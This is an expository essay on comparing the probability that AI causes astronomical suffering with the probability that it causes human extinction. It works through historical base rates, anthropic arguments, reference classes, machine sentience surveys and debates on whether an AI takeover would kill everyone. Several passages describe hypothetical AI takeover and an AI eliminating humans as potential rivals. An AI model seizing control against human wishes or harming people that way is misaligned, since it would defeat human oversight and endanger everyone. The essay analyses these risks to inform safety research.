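A second method gives an upper limit on *p*. If *p* were high, an empty record would be unlikely. The limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of an empty record falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For a long record, this value is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

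Short records support much weaker conclusions than people tend to think. Yudkowsky retells a story from the writer Nassim Taleb about a trader whose strategy made almost $80 million over six years without a bad quarter, and who then lost $300 million at once. Six years is 24 quarters, and by the rule of three, 24 quarters without a disaster exclude only quarterly chances of disaster above about 12%.

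*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2,002 probability of extinction in the next century, about 0.05%, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15%. Critch and Krueger use only the last 100 centuries, in which nature hasn't changed much, and get at most about 1%, twenty times the Laplace estimate from the longer record.

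Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same 200,000 years but set stricter standards. They almost rule out an annual extinction risk above 1 in 14,000, because at that rate humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. They think the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000. Per century, the two limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

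Those 2,000 centuries contain no astronomical suffering caused by AI either, so each rule gives an s-risk the same probability as extinction. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, which seems to support Daniel strongly.

The rules give the same figures for anything that has never happened, and AI existed in almost none of the centuries they count. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they use nuclear weapons to show how quickly a new technology can exceed those limits. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. By those odds, if only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious annual limit.

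Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its founders, made the same mistake about financial markets. Its model of past markets gave a negligible probability to the conditions that arose in 1998, when the fund began to lose $100 million a day. The founders later called those conditions a "10-sigma event", which would make them almost impossibly rare. Yudkowsky replies that they obviously weren't that improbable.

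Counting only the years with capable AI systems doesn't help. With four such years, Laplace's rule gives a 1-in-6 chance that AI causes extinction next year and the same chance that it causes astronomical suffering. The rule would also give a 1-in-6 chance to any other outcome that has never occurred, so seven mutually exclusive outcomes of this kind would have a total probability of 117%. With such a short record, the result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely, and that assumption is the same for every unprecedented outcome.

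### Records that only survivors can read

The record may still differ for the two outcomes. If astronomical suffering had begun on Earth in the past, some of its victims might be around to report it, whereas nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out. People who look for a past human extinction are therefore certain not to find one, however likely it was. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence people can collect depends on whether they exist to collect it.

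Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records are misleading about the worst disasters because only survivors can consult them. They imagine a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such worlds, people would remain in the 500 without an eruption and in 50 of the 500 with one. An eruption would therefore appear in the records of 50 of the 550 surviving worlds, or 1 in 11. Survivors who took that as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

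The underestimate grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events certain to wipe out humanity. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) lists this among the standard problems with using historical data.

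If this is right, it counts against Daniel, because the empty record would lower the probability of astronomical suffering but not that of extinction. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50% when there are no trials and 0.05% after 2,000 centuries without an occurrence, so in the most extreme case astronomical suffering would be about a thousandth as probable as extinction.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the effect doesn't exist. On this view, humanity's survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, because people would probably have died out long ago if such eruptions were frequent. Thomas thinks it is a mistake to take survival as given and consider only the rest of the record.

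For example, one theory might give an eruption a 1-in-2 chance in each period, while a rival theory gives it a 1-in-11 chance. Under both theories, people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. The survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption.

| What the survivors learn | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Theory it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
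| They survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods is evidence of a rate higher than 1 in 11. But the first row outweighs this effect, and together the two rows favor the rate that survivors would have found by simply counting. The odds between the two theories are 72 to 1, the same as they would be for a coin that came up heads once in 11 tosses, where survival plays no part.

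Thomas supports this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, safe from Earth's eruptions. Jill could have found Earth dead, but she finds Jack alive and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. He couldn't have found Earth dead, but Thomas sees no reason why that should make the same facts weaker evidence for him.

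In the usual argument for the anthropic shadow, humanity is like someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. If they catch only big fish, they learn nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that if someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish. The existence of people after 2,000 centuries is more like the designed net, because whether people still exist depends on how dangerous the world is.

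The forum discussion *against anthropic shadow* makes a similar point with Russian roulette. Suppose someone has one of two guns, one that fires on average once in six pulls and one that fires five times in six. If they are still alive after three pulls, they are 125 times as likely to have the safer gun as the other one, even though they could not have observed their own death. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* also criticizes the argument that surviving the Cold War is no evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low, because we could only have been born in a world that survived.

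A small effect may remain under some theories of how people should reason about their place among all observers. In the comments on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, one reader starts with even odds between an annual extinction risk of 1 in 2 and one of 1 in 10. After one year of survival, the two main theories both lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%, as ordinary probability theory does. Lukas Finnveden replies that the theories give different answers if there are two inhabited planets, in which case one of them gives 38.5%. But Finnveden doesn't think any significant shadow is real, and 38.5% is still far below 50%.

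Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the possible bias more seriously than Thomas does, but they also calculate that it has little effect. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have short histories. Our long history is therefore evidence against very high rates. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The correction is much larger only if intelligent observers almost always need close to 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible.

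The supposed difference between the two outcomes is incomplete, because astronomical suffering would also leave no human witnesses if the AI responsible had killed everyone first, or if it all happened in a distant galaxy. Thomas's argument is convincing, so the empty record isn't weaker evidence about extinction than about suffering, though it is very weak evidence about either when the cause is AI.

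### Borrowing the record of similar events

Forecasters who can't find a precedent often look for a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency they can count. An insurer who knows nothing about a new driver starts from the accident rate of other drivers in the same city. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried this for the risk that AI far more capable than people causes human extinction. The table shows the figures for a fifty-year period.

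| Reference class | Range | Weighted average | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly capable species, such as humans | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | AI may not threaten people in the way people threaten animals |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | An AI can pursue goals, so it may do more damage than an accident |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | Someone has to decide which inventions seemed threatening |
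| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | The figure extrapolates from small accidents to eight billion deaths |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | A faulty car is very unlike a misaligned AI |

The probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on how one combines the classes, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Freitas-Groff offers these figures as a starting point for further argument and warns that they involve many judgment calls.

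The class of earlier inventions shows how much those judgments matter. None of the inventions killed everyone, so the estimate comes from a variant of Laplace's rule, 0.5 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of inventions. This variant gives more initial weight to very low and very high probabilities. Freitas-Groff counted both individual inventions and broader categories, and that choice alone changes the estimate tenfold. The lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to about 81 inventions, and the highest, 6.3%, to about seven.

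Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%, well above those for extinction. This matters for the probability ratio because astronomical suffering could occur in futures where AI controls a great deal and people survive.

The document contains no estimate for astronomical suffering, and it isn't obvious how to make one. If the reference class is newly capable species, the human record suggests that extinction is more likely, because humans have wiped out many more species than they have put in factory farms. But someone who counts individual animals instead of species could reach the opposite conclusion.

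Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole exercise fails because extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. In their view, some events have better reference classes than others. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one, and an insurer who compared a driver with a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder. The forecaster Philip Tetlock has noted that Greece leaving the euro would have been the first exit of its kind, but could also have been classed as a failed negotiation or a country's withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction much harder still. They think extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

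They accept one estimate of extinction risk, the one for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls with size. This lets them extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record, but nobody has a comparable law for AI.

A forecaster's track record can't make up for the missing precedent either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it accurately, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, we would have to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So if one person puts an s-risk at 1% and another at one in a million, we can't use their past success to decide whom to believe.

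Freitas-Groff anticipates part of the objection, which forecasters call "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other with a new class. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to get a high or a low figure. People who compare AI with the arrival of humans will be much more worried than those who compare it with asteroids.

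Both positions can be right, because they set different standards. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government could justify a costly policy with these numbers, and a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is clearly too wide for that. Freitas-Groff asks where a curious person should start, and the range does make it hard to defend a figure like one in a billion. But the range is far too wide to settle the probability ratio. If the chance of an AI-related s-risk is 0.1%, the ratio of s-risk to extinction is 10 when extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance and 0.006 when it has a 1 in 6 chance. The choice of reference class for extinction alone can change the ratio more than a thousandfold.

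Another way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to break it into steps. Beard and colleagues, who reviewed 67 estimates of catastrophic risks, describe researchers who did this for a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. Accidental infections and failures of containment have both happened, so one can estimate the chance of each and multiply them. Two teams who used the same model for the same laboratory research still got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. But anyone who disagrees with the result can see which step they disagree about, and the method can treat extinction and astronomical suffering differently, because the two outcomes don't require the same steps.

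## What has to happen for extinction and for astronomical suffering

Extinction and astronomical suffering caused by AI both begin with very capable AI, but their other conditions differ. An AI could kill everyone even if no machine ever had an experience, and astronomical suffering doesn't require any deaths. Listing the conditions for each outcome makes it easier to see which disagreements change the ratio of their probabilities.

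### The conditions for each outcome

People who worry about AI-caused extinction usually have in mind an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. For extinction to happen this way, someone has to build very capable AI, the AI has to take over, and everyone has to die as a result.

People could also cause extinction by misusing AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) treats this as a separate route from AI that acts on its own. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. Some of these events would leave a few survivors, so they would not count as extinction.

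An s-risk requires very capable AI, expansion to a vast scale, beings that can suffer, and severe suffering among them. It can happen with or without a takeover.

The expansion may not have to go far. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of them had a life as bad as a battery hen's, that would be 10¹⁹ miserable lives, nearly three million times the number of animals killed in fifty years of meat production. An s-risk in Daniel's original sense could therefore happen around our own sun. Sotala and Gloor add that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. People who expect that much expansion and use the definition with a moving threshold may find suffering around one star too small to count.

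### A formula for the ratio

Suppose that very capable AI exists, and count only extinction through takeover. Let *m* be the chance of a takeover and *k* the chance that a takeover kills everyone. Let s₁ be the chance of an s-risk if there is a takeover and s₂ the chance if there isn't. Then:

probability ratio = [m·s₁ + (1 − m)·s₂] ÷ (m·k)

The table shows three illustrations with hypothetical figures. Each assumes a 20% chance of takeover and a 50% chance that a takeover kills everyone, which makes extinction 10% likely.

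| s₁ | s₂ | Chance of an s-risk | Chance of extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.8% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.18% | 10% | 0.018 |

Daniel's claim is clearly true in the top row and clearly false in the bottom row, even though all three rows describe people who agree completely about extinction. In the middle row, futures without a takeover contribute almost half of the s-risk (0.8 of 1.8 percentage points) because they are four times as likely as futures with one.

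The chance that anyone builds very capable AI does not appear in the formula, because both outcomes depend on it and it cancels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all office work. Someone who thinks the true figure is 8% should consider extinction and s-risks each ten times less likely than the median expert does, but has no reason to change the ratio. Arguments about how soon AI will surpass people are therefore mostly irrelevant to Daniel's comparison.

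The condition cancels fully only if the same AI is capable of causing both outcomes. A system that can help design a deadly virus may be far less capable than one that can build computers around a star. If only half of the futures with AI capable of causing extinction also contain AI capable of vast expansion, the ratio falls by half. If misuse adds 2 percentage points to the 10% chance of extinction in the middle row, the ratio also falls, from 0.18 to 0.15.

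### Who has the burden of proof

Daniel's burden-of-proof claim depends on his final premise, that s-risks need nothing new. Taken strictly, that premise is wrong, because extinction doesn't require sentient machines, expansion beyond Earth or severe suffering on a vast scale. Someone who accepts every step of the argument for extinction but believes that no computer will ever feel pain can consistently conclude that AI is very unlikely to cause an s-risk.

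Daniel may have meant only that people who study AI risk already discuss these possibilities. They do, and he mentions that Bostrom had written about sentient simulations under the name "mindcrime". But people also discuss possibilities they consider very unlikely.

Extinction requires a takeover (or misuse) that kills everyone, whereas an s-risk can happen without a takeover or any deaths. The conditions for an s-risk are therefore not simply those for extinction plus others, and we can't tell which outcome is more likely by counting conditions.

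Daniel's claim is partly right. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone already takes superintelligent machines seriously, so they can't dismiss s-risks just because such machines sound like science fiction. They have to name a condition that only s-risks require and explain why it probably won't hold. To conclude that an s-risk is less than a hundredth as likely as extinction, they need reasons to put its chance below 0.1%. But Daniel also needs reasons if he wants to say an s-risk is half as likely as extinction. He would have to justify a 5% chance, and he can't do that by pointing out that his opponents haven't argued for a lower number.

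### Pascal's wager

Daniel told the audience that the one thing to remember about the probability of s-risks was that the argument is not Pascal's wager. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk version of the talk, Pascal relied on "one arbitrarily selected ancient collection of books". Nobody can show that the hell in those books is more likely than a rival hell that punishes people for following them, so the threats give no clear guidance about what to do.

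The conditions for an s-risk are different because there can be evidence for or against each of them. Neuroscience may tell us more about what suffering requires, and engineers can study whether large-scale expansion through space is feasible. Two people who disagree about s-risks can find the condition they disagree about, and either could change their mind. Daniel's reply therefore shows that people can investigate how probable an s-risk is.

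His reply leaves the size of that probability open. Suppose someone gives expansion an 80% chance and sentient machines a 73% chance, but thinks severe suffering would follow only one time in a million. They could reasonably put the overall probability at about six in ten million. If they still made s-risks their top priority because the stakes are so large, they would be reasoning much as Pascal did.

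Some of Daniel's readers did reason like this. When the Center on Long-Term Risk talk appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential catastrophe without being a million times less likely, so focusing on s-risks was correct. Another replied that taking moral uncertainty seriously should push people away from this "fanatical view". The first commenter's argument would work at almost any probability, so it depends much less on Daniel's claim about the ratio than Daniel's own argument does.

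### Whether a machine can suffer

Most routes to an s-risk require artificial sentience. AI could also cause one by spreading biological life to other planets, but an s-risk would be much less likely without artificial sentience.

The main argument that machines could have experiences rests on computational functionalism. *The state of AI consciousness research* explains this as the view that a state is conscious because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Most leading theories of consciousness assume some version of it. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a person becomes conscious of information when it becomes available to many specialized brain processes at once. Software could be built to share information in the same way.

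The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad (2025) in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave other reasons. Some mentioned the neuron-replacement thought experiment that Daniel used. Others argued that training an AI in a complex environment puts it under pressures like those that produced animal minds. A few thought it narrow-minded to assume that only living tissue can have experiences.

Opponents think functionalism leaves out something essential. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that copying the functions associated with consciousness would not by itself show that experience is present. On biological views like his, experience may depend on what living bodies do to stay alive. The philosopher John Searle made the related point in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

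Other theories rule out consciousness in ordinary computers without requiring life. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. It implies that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, even while simulating a whole human brain. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks consciousness depends on quantum processes in tiny tubes inside cells, according to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026). The paper also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that some AI systems already have subjective experiences.

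If Tononi or Penrose is right, artificial sentience may still be possible on unusual hardware. But an AI would need a reason to build that hardware, and would be much less likely to create minds that suffer by accident while running ordinary programs.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to combine such views in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Their model covers 13 stances on consciousness, from formal theories to the informal idea that something is conscious if it seems like a person when you talk to it. Experts judge how likely a system is to have each of 206 properties, such as representing itself differently from other things. The model calculates how strongly these judgments support consciousness under each stance, then averages the results, weighting each by how plausible a small group of experts found the stance.

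In Shiller and colleagues' model, the evidence was against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, but not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger. The evidence strongly favored consciousness in chickens and very strongly favored it in humans. The researchers urge particular caution about the exact probabilities. The comparisons between systems are more useful, and they suggest that AI became a better candidate for consciousness as it grew more sophisticated.

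But a conscious machine might not be able to suffer. It could have visual experiences without anything feeling bad to it. Sotala and Gloor point out that the requirements for suffering affect how common it would be. If simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that doesn't care about suffering is likely to run huge numbers of them for other purposes. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, such an AI would create fewer suffering minds.

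### Forecasts of digital minds

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Four reported no specific expertise.

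| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone or something will ever create one | 73% |
| Created by 2025 | 4.5% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |

Only 8 of the 66 people who answered thought digital minds would probably never exist. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, so they warn that the sample likely contains too many people who consider such minds plausible or important.

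A larger survey of 582 AI researchers, who were less likely to have a special interest in the topic, produced similar figures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives their median probabilities for AI with subjective experience as 1% by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) adds that the survey also covered 838 members of the American public, and that the median estimates for 2034 were between 25% and 30%. The similarity between the surveys suggests that special interest in the topic did not greatly skew Caviola and Saad's results. The similarity between researchers and the public may mean that AI specialists know little more about consciousness than anyone else does.

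Experts are much more skeptical that existing AI systems are conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 3% accepted or leaned toward the view that current AI systems are conscious, and about 82% rejected or leaned against it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes more recent surveys in which experts take future artificial consciousness seriously but are much more doubtful about current systems.

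Caviola and Saad's 73% could be too low or too high as an estimate of the condition for an s-risk. It could be too low because they asked only about minds with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare, which excludes simpler minds that could suffer in enormous numbers. Many participants also lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might prevent anyone from creating digital minds. Some of them counted human extinction or loss of control as such a catastrophe, although an AI that has taken over could still create digital minds itself. The 73% could be too high because the forecast comes true if even one digital mind is created, while an s-risk requires a vast number.

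Participants did expect numbers to grow quickly. Their median forecast, assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. That is still tiny compared with 10²⁵ minds. The number also depends on where one digital mind ends and another begins, and Caviola and Saad could not find a suitable rule for deciding this. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) mentions the possibility that every conversation with an AI system creates a conscious being that ceases to exist when the conversation ends, which would make the numbers enormous even without expansion into space.

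### Whether the suffering would be severe

The chance of an s-risk after a takeover can be split into three factors:

s₁ = e × c × d

Here *e* is the chance of expansion to a vast scale, *c* the chance that the resulting civilization contains great numbers of minds that can suffer, and *d* the chance that many of them suffer severely. Each is conditional on the ones before it.

Suppose *e* is 0.8, *c* is 0.73, and an s-risk is five times as likely with a takeover as without one. With the earlier values for takeover and extinction, *d* must be about 24% for a ratio of one half, about 5% for one tenth, and about 0.5% for one hundredth.

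These figures suggest that disagreement about the ratio comes more from *d* than from artificial sentience. Lowering the probability of sentient machines from 73% to 10% reduces the ratio about sevenfold, but two reasonable people can easily differ a hundredfold about *d*, which no survey has measured.

Caviola and Saad's participants predicted the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one is created. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the average was 4.4. About 20% expected overall welfare to be negative. Some participants thought developers would design digital minds to be happy, or that happy ones would work better. Others expected people to neglect or mistreat minds whose suffering they didn't recognize.

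An s-risk could occur even if happiness outweighed suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three bad outcomes. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this adds up to far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. In a "net suffering outcome", mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point. In a "pan-generational" net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones over all of history. Daniel's original definition of an s-risk requires only the astronomical outcome, which is also the easiest to reach.

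Several arguments that terrible futures are unlikely apply mainly to the other two outcomes. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's suggestion that some civilizations will use part of their resources to produce as much pleasure as possible, and that others may do the same for suffering. Even a weak preference for pleasure could then leave more happiness than suffering overall. But there could still be an astronomical amount of suffering if anyone produces it efficiently, for instance to extort those who want to prevent it.

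Other arguments apply to all three. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a civilization able to settle space on a massive scale could probably also make its inhabitants' lives worth living. People want a good future, and hardly anyone wants a bad one. West argued in 2017 that people are "not evil, just lazy", that they tolerate factory farms because the farms produce meat efficiently, and that they will abandon the farms if growing meat from cells becomes cheaper.

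Sotala and Gloor reply that people often fail to use technology for everyone's benefit. About 795 million people were going hungry at the time, although a third of all food went to waste. Efficiency may not help, since an efficient process could still cause suffering. They think factory farming supports this worry, because it became common while technology was improving human lives.

These arguments about what people want apply mostly to s₂. If AI systems have taken over, the outcome depends on their goals, and human reluctance to cause suffering offers little protection. But s₂ isn't zero even if people keep control and AI does what they intend. DiGiovanni notes that people with ordinary human values might spread sentient life widely without doing much about the suffering in it, and that AI that reliably obeys its users would also obey malevolent ones.

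DiGiovanni also gives two general reasons to expect a low probability. There is no direct evidence of s-risks, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. The lack of direct evidence is a weak reason, for the same reason that an empty historical record is weak evidence. The point about goals is much stronger, and Daniel accepts it. So *d* depends mainly on how likely severe suffering is to arise as a side effect, through conflict or from a mistake in training.

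### Whether takeover means extinction

Halving *k* doubles the ratio, so *k* affects the ratio as much as the chance of suffering does, but discussions of AI risk often omit it. Lawfare's review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* identifies three open questions on which the book's argument depends: how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds superhuman AI. The review's list does not include whether an AI that overthrew humanity would go on to kill everyone.

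Soares answered that question in an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?* He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can achieve more with more resources. Living things contain energy that the AI can use. He recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The sun offers far more energy, but the AI can take both. If it surrounds the sun with solar collectors, the Earth freezes anyway.

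The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people deliberately. A species that has built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival. Soares thinks eliminating people would be easier than watching them forever.

Soares answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by saying that we keep them because we don't yet have a better way to get what they provide, and that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses survive because some people like them. An AI that liked people might keep them too, but Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

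The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, which is less extreme than extinction. He thinks Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guesses the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources, mostly because keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very weak preference for human survival could outweigh that. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

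Christiano therefore thinks AI is less likely to kill people out of simple indifference than for three other reasons. AI systems might fight one another and need every advantage, including resources that people depend on. A fairly weak AI might have to kill many people to win. Or an AI might have a goal that is incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant data center.

Soares answered that the essay covers only an AI that is completely indifferent, whereas Christiano was describing one that cares a little. He also said he wasn't highly confident that nobody would survive in some form, since, for instance, aliens might trade with the AI for copies of human minds. So they disagree mostly about whether AI would care at all, and partly about what counts as survival. Soares doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces people with an improved imitation of them.

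Ryan Greenblatt has published the most detailed estimate of *k*, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%, and expects about half of all people to die on average. Like Christiano, he thinks an AI would need very little of its resources to spare people, probably well under a billionth.

His 25% comes from three sources. The largest is industrial expansion, which he gives a 15% chance of killing everyone, for example through factories that boil the oceans. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, but a 20% chance that slight motivation wouldn't be enough. AI that actively wants to kill people adds about 4%, and killing during the takeover adds roughly another 5%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and in earlier comments on Soares's essay he put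 the chance of extinction at about one third.

One reader of the notes accepts most of Greenblatt's reasoning but gives only a 10% to 15% chance that AI would care even a little. The reader expects any concern for humans left in a misaligned AI's goals to be badly distorted, so that the AI might simulate crude imitations of people and have them praise it all day. If this is right, *k* is probably well above 25%.

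*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that a takeover would probably kill either nearly everyone or relatively few people. People who saw the oceans boiling would fight, so the AI would have to defeat them completely. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit the damage from an attack until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few crashes have the exact speed and angle that would kill half the passengers.

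Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. That estimate is consistent with takeovers accounting for both the 29% and the 8%, in which case *k* is at most 29 ÷ 37, or about 0.78.

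*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who said that perhaps the most common argument there against AI-caused extinction was the difficulty of killing every human. This is a good argument against extinction from a single disaster, such as an engineered virus, because a few isolated groups would probably survive. It is weaker if AI permanently controls the planet, because the AI could keep searching for survivors indefinitely.

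In the middle row of the earlier table, the chance of an s-risk is 1.8%. The ratio is then 0.36 with Greenblatt's *k* of 0.25, about 0.12 with Levin's upper limit of 0.78, and 0.09 if a takeover always kills everyone. People who think AI would spare humanity therefore have more reason to accept Daniel's comparison, even if they don't think astronomical suffering is any more likely.

*k* and s₁ may depend on each other. If an AI kills everyone by expanding as fast as it can, the same expansion gives it the scale that an s-risk requires. But *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* points out that a paperclip machine has no reason to torment anyone, whereas a more humanlike AI might be more inclined to make people suffer. It might also be more likely to keep them alive. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 0.9 and s₁ is 0.02 for an alien AI, while *k* is 0.2 and s₁ is 0.1 for a humanlike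 one. Counting only futures with a takeover, the ratio is about 0.02 for the alien AI and 0.5 for the humanlike one.

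## Suffering as a side effect of other goals

An AI built to make paperclips may have no reason to torment anyone, but it would need workers, and it might need to predict how people or aliens will behave. If some of the programs it runs for these purposes can suffer, it could cause astronomical suffering without aiming to.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that such a machine would simply fill the galaxy with paperclips and leave it lifeless. To spread that far, it would have to do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and run many intelligent robots to maintain its mines and factories. Tomasik adds that a machine without general intelligence could hardly drive humanity extinct. So nearly any AI that could kill everyone would also have uses for huge numbers of sophisticated programs. It doesn't follow that those programs would be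 sentient or would suffer.

### Programs that feel pain at work

An AI that runs a large industry needs its worker programs to do their jobs and avoid serious mistakes. Animals avoid damage partly by feeling pain. In the Center on Long-Term Risk version of the talk, Daniel suggests that worker programs might learn the way people learn not to touch a hot plate. Sotala and Gloor reason that pain may be the simplest way to guide behavior, since evolution arrived at it. They add that people feel empathy because it helped our ancestors get along, which an AI that already controls everything has no need to do.

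The workers might have little happiness to offset their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that provides everything its workers need and aims to keep them dependent would have a use for negative emotions but little use for positive ones. However, the theory is about humans and may not apply to software.

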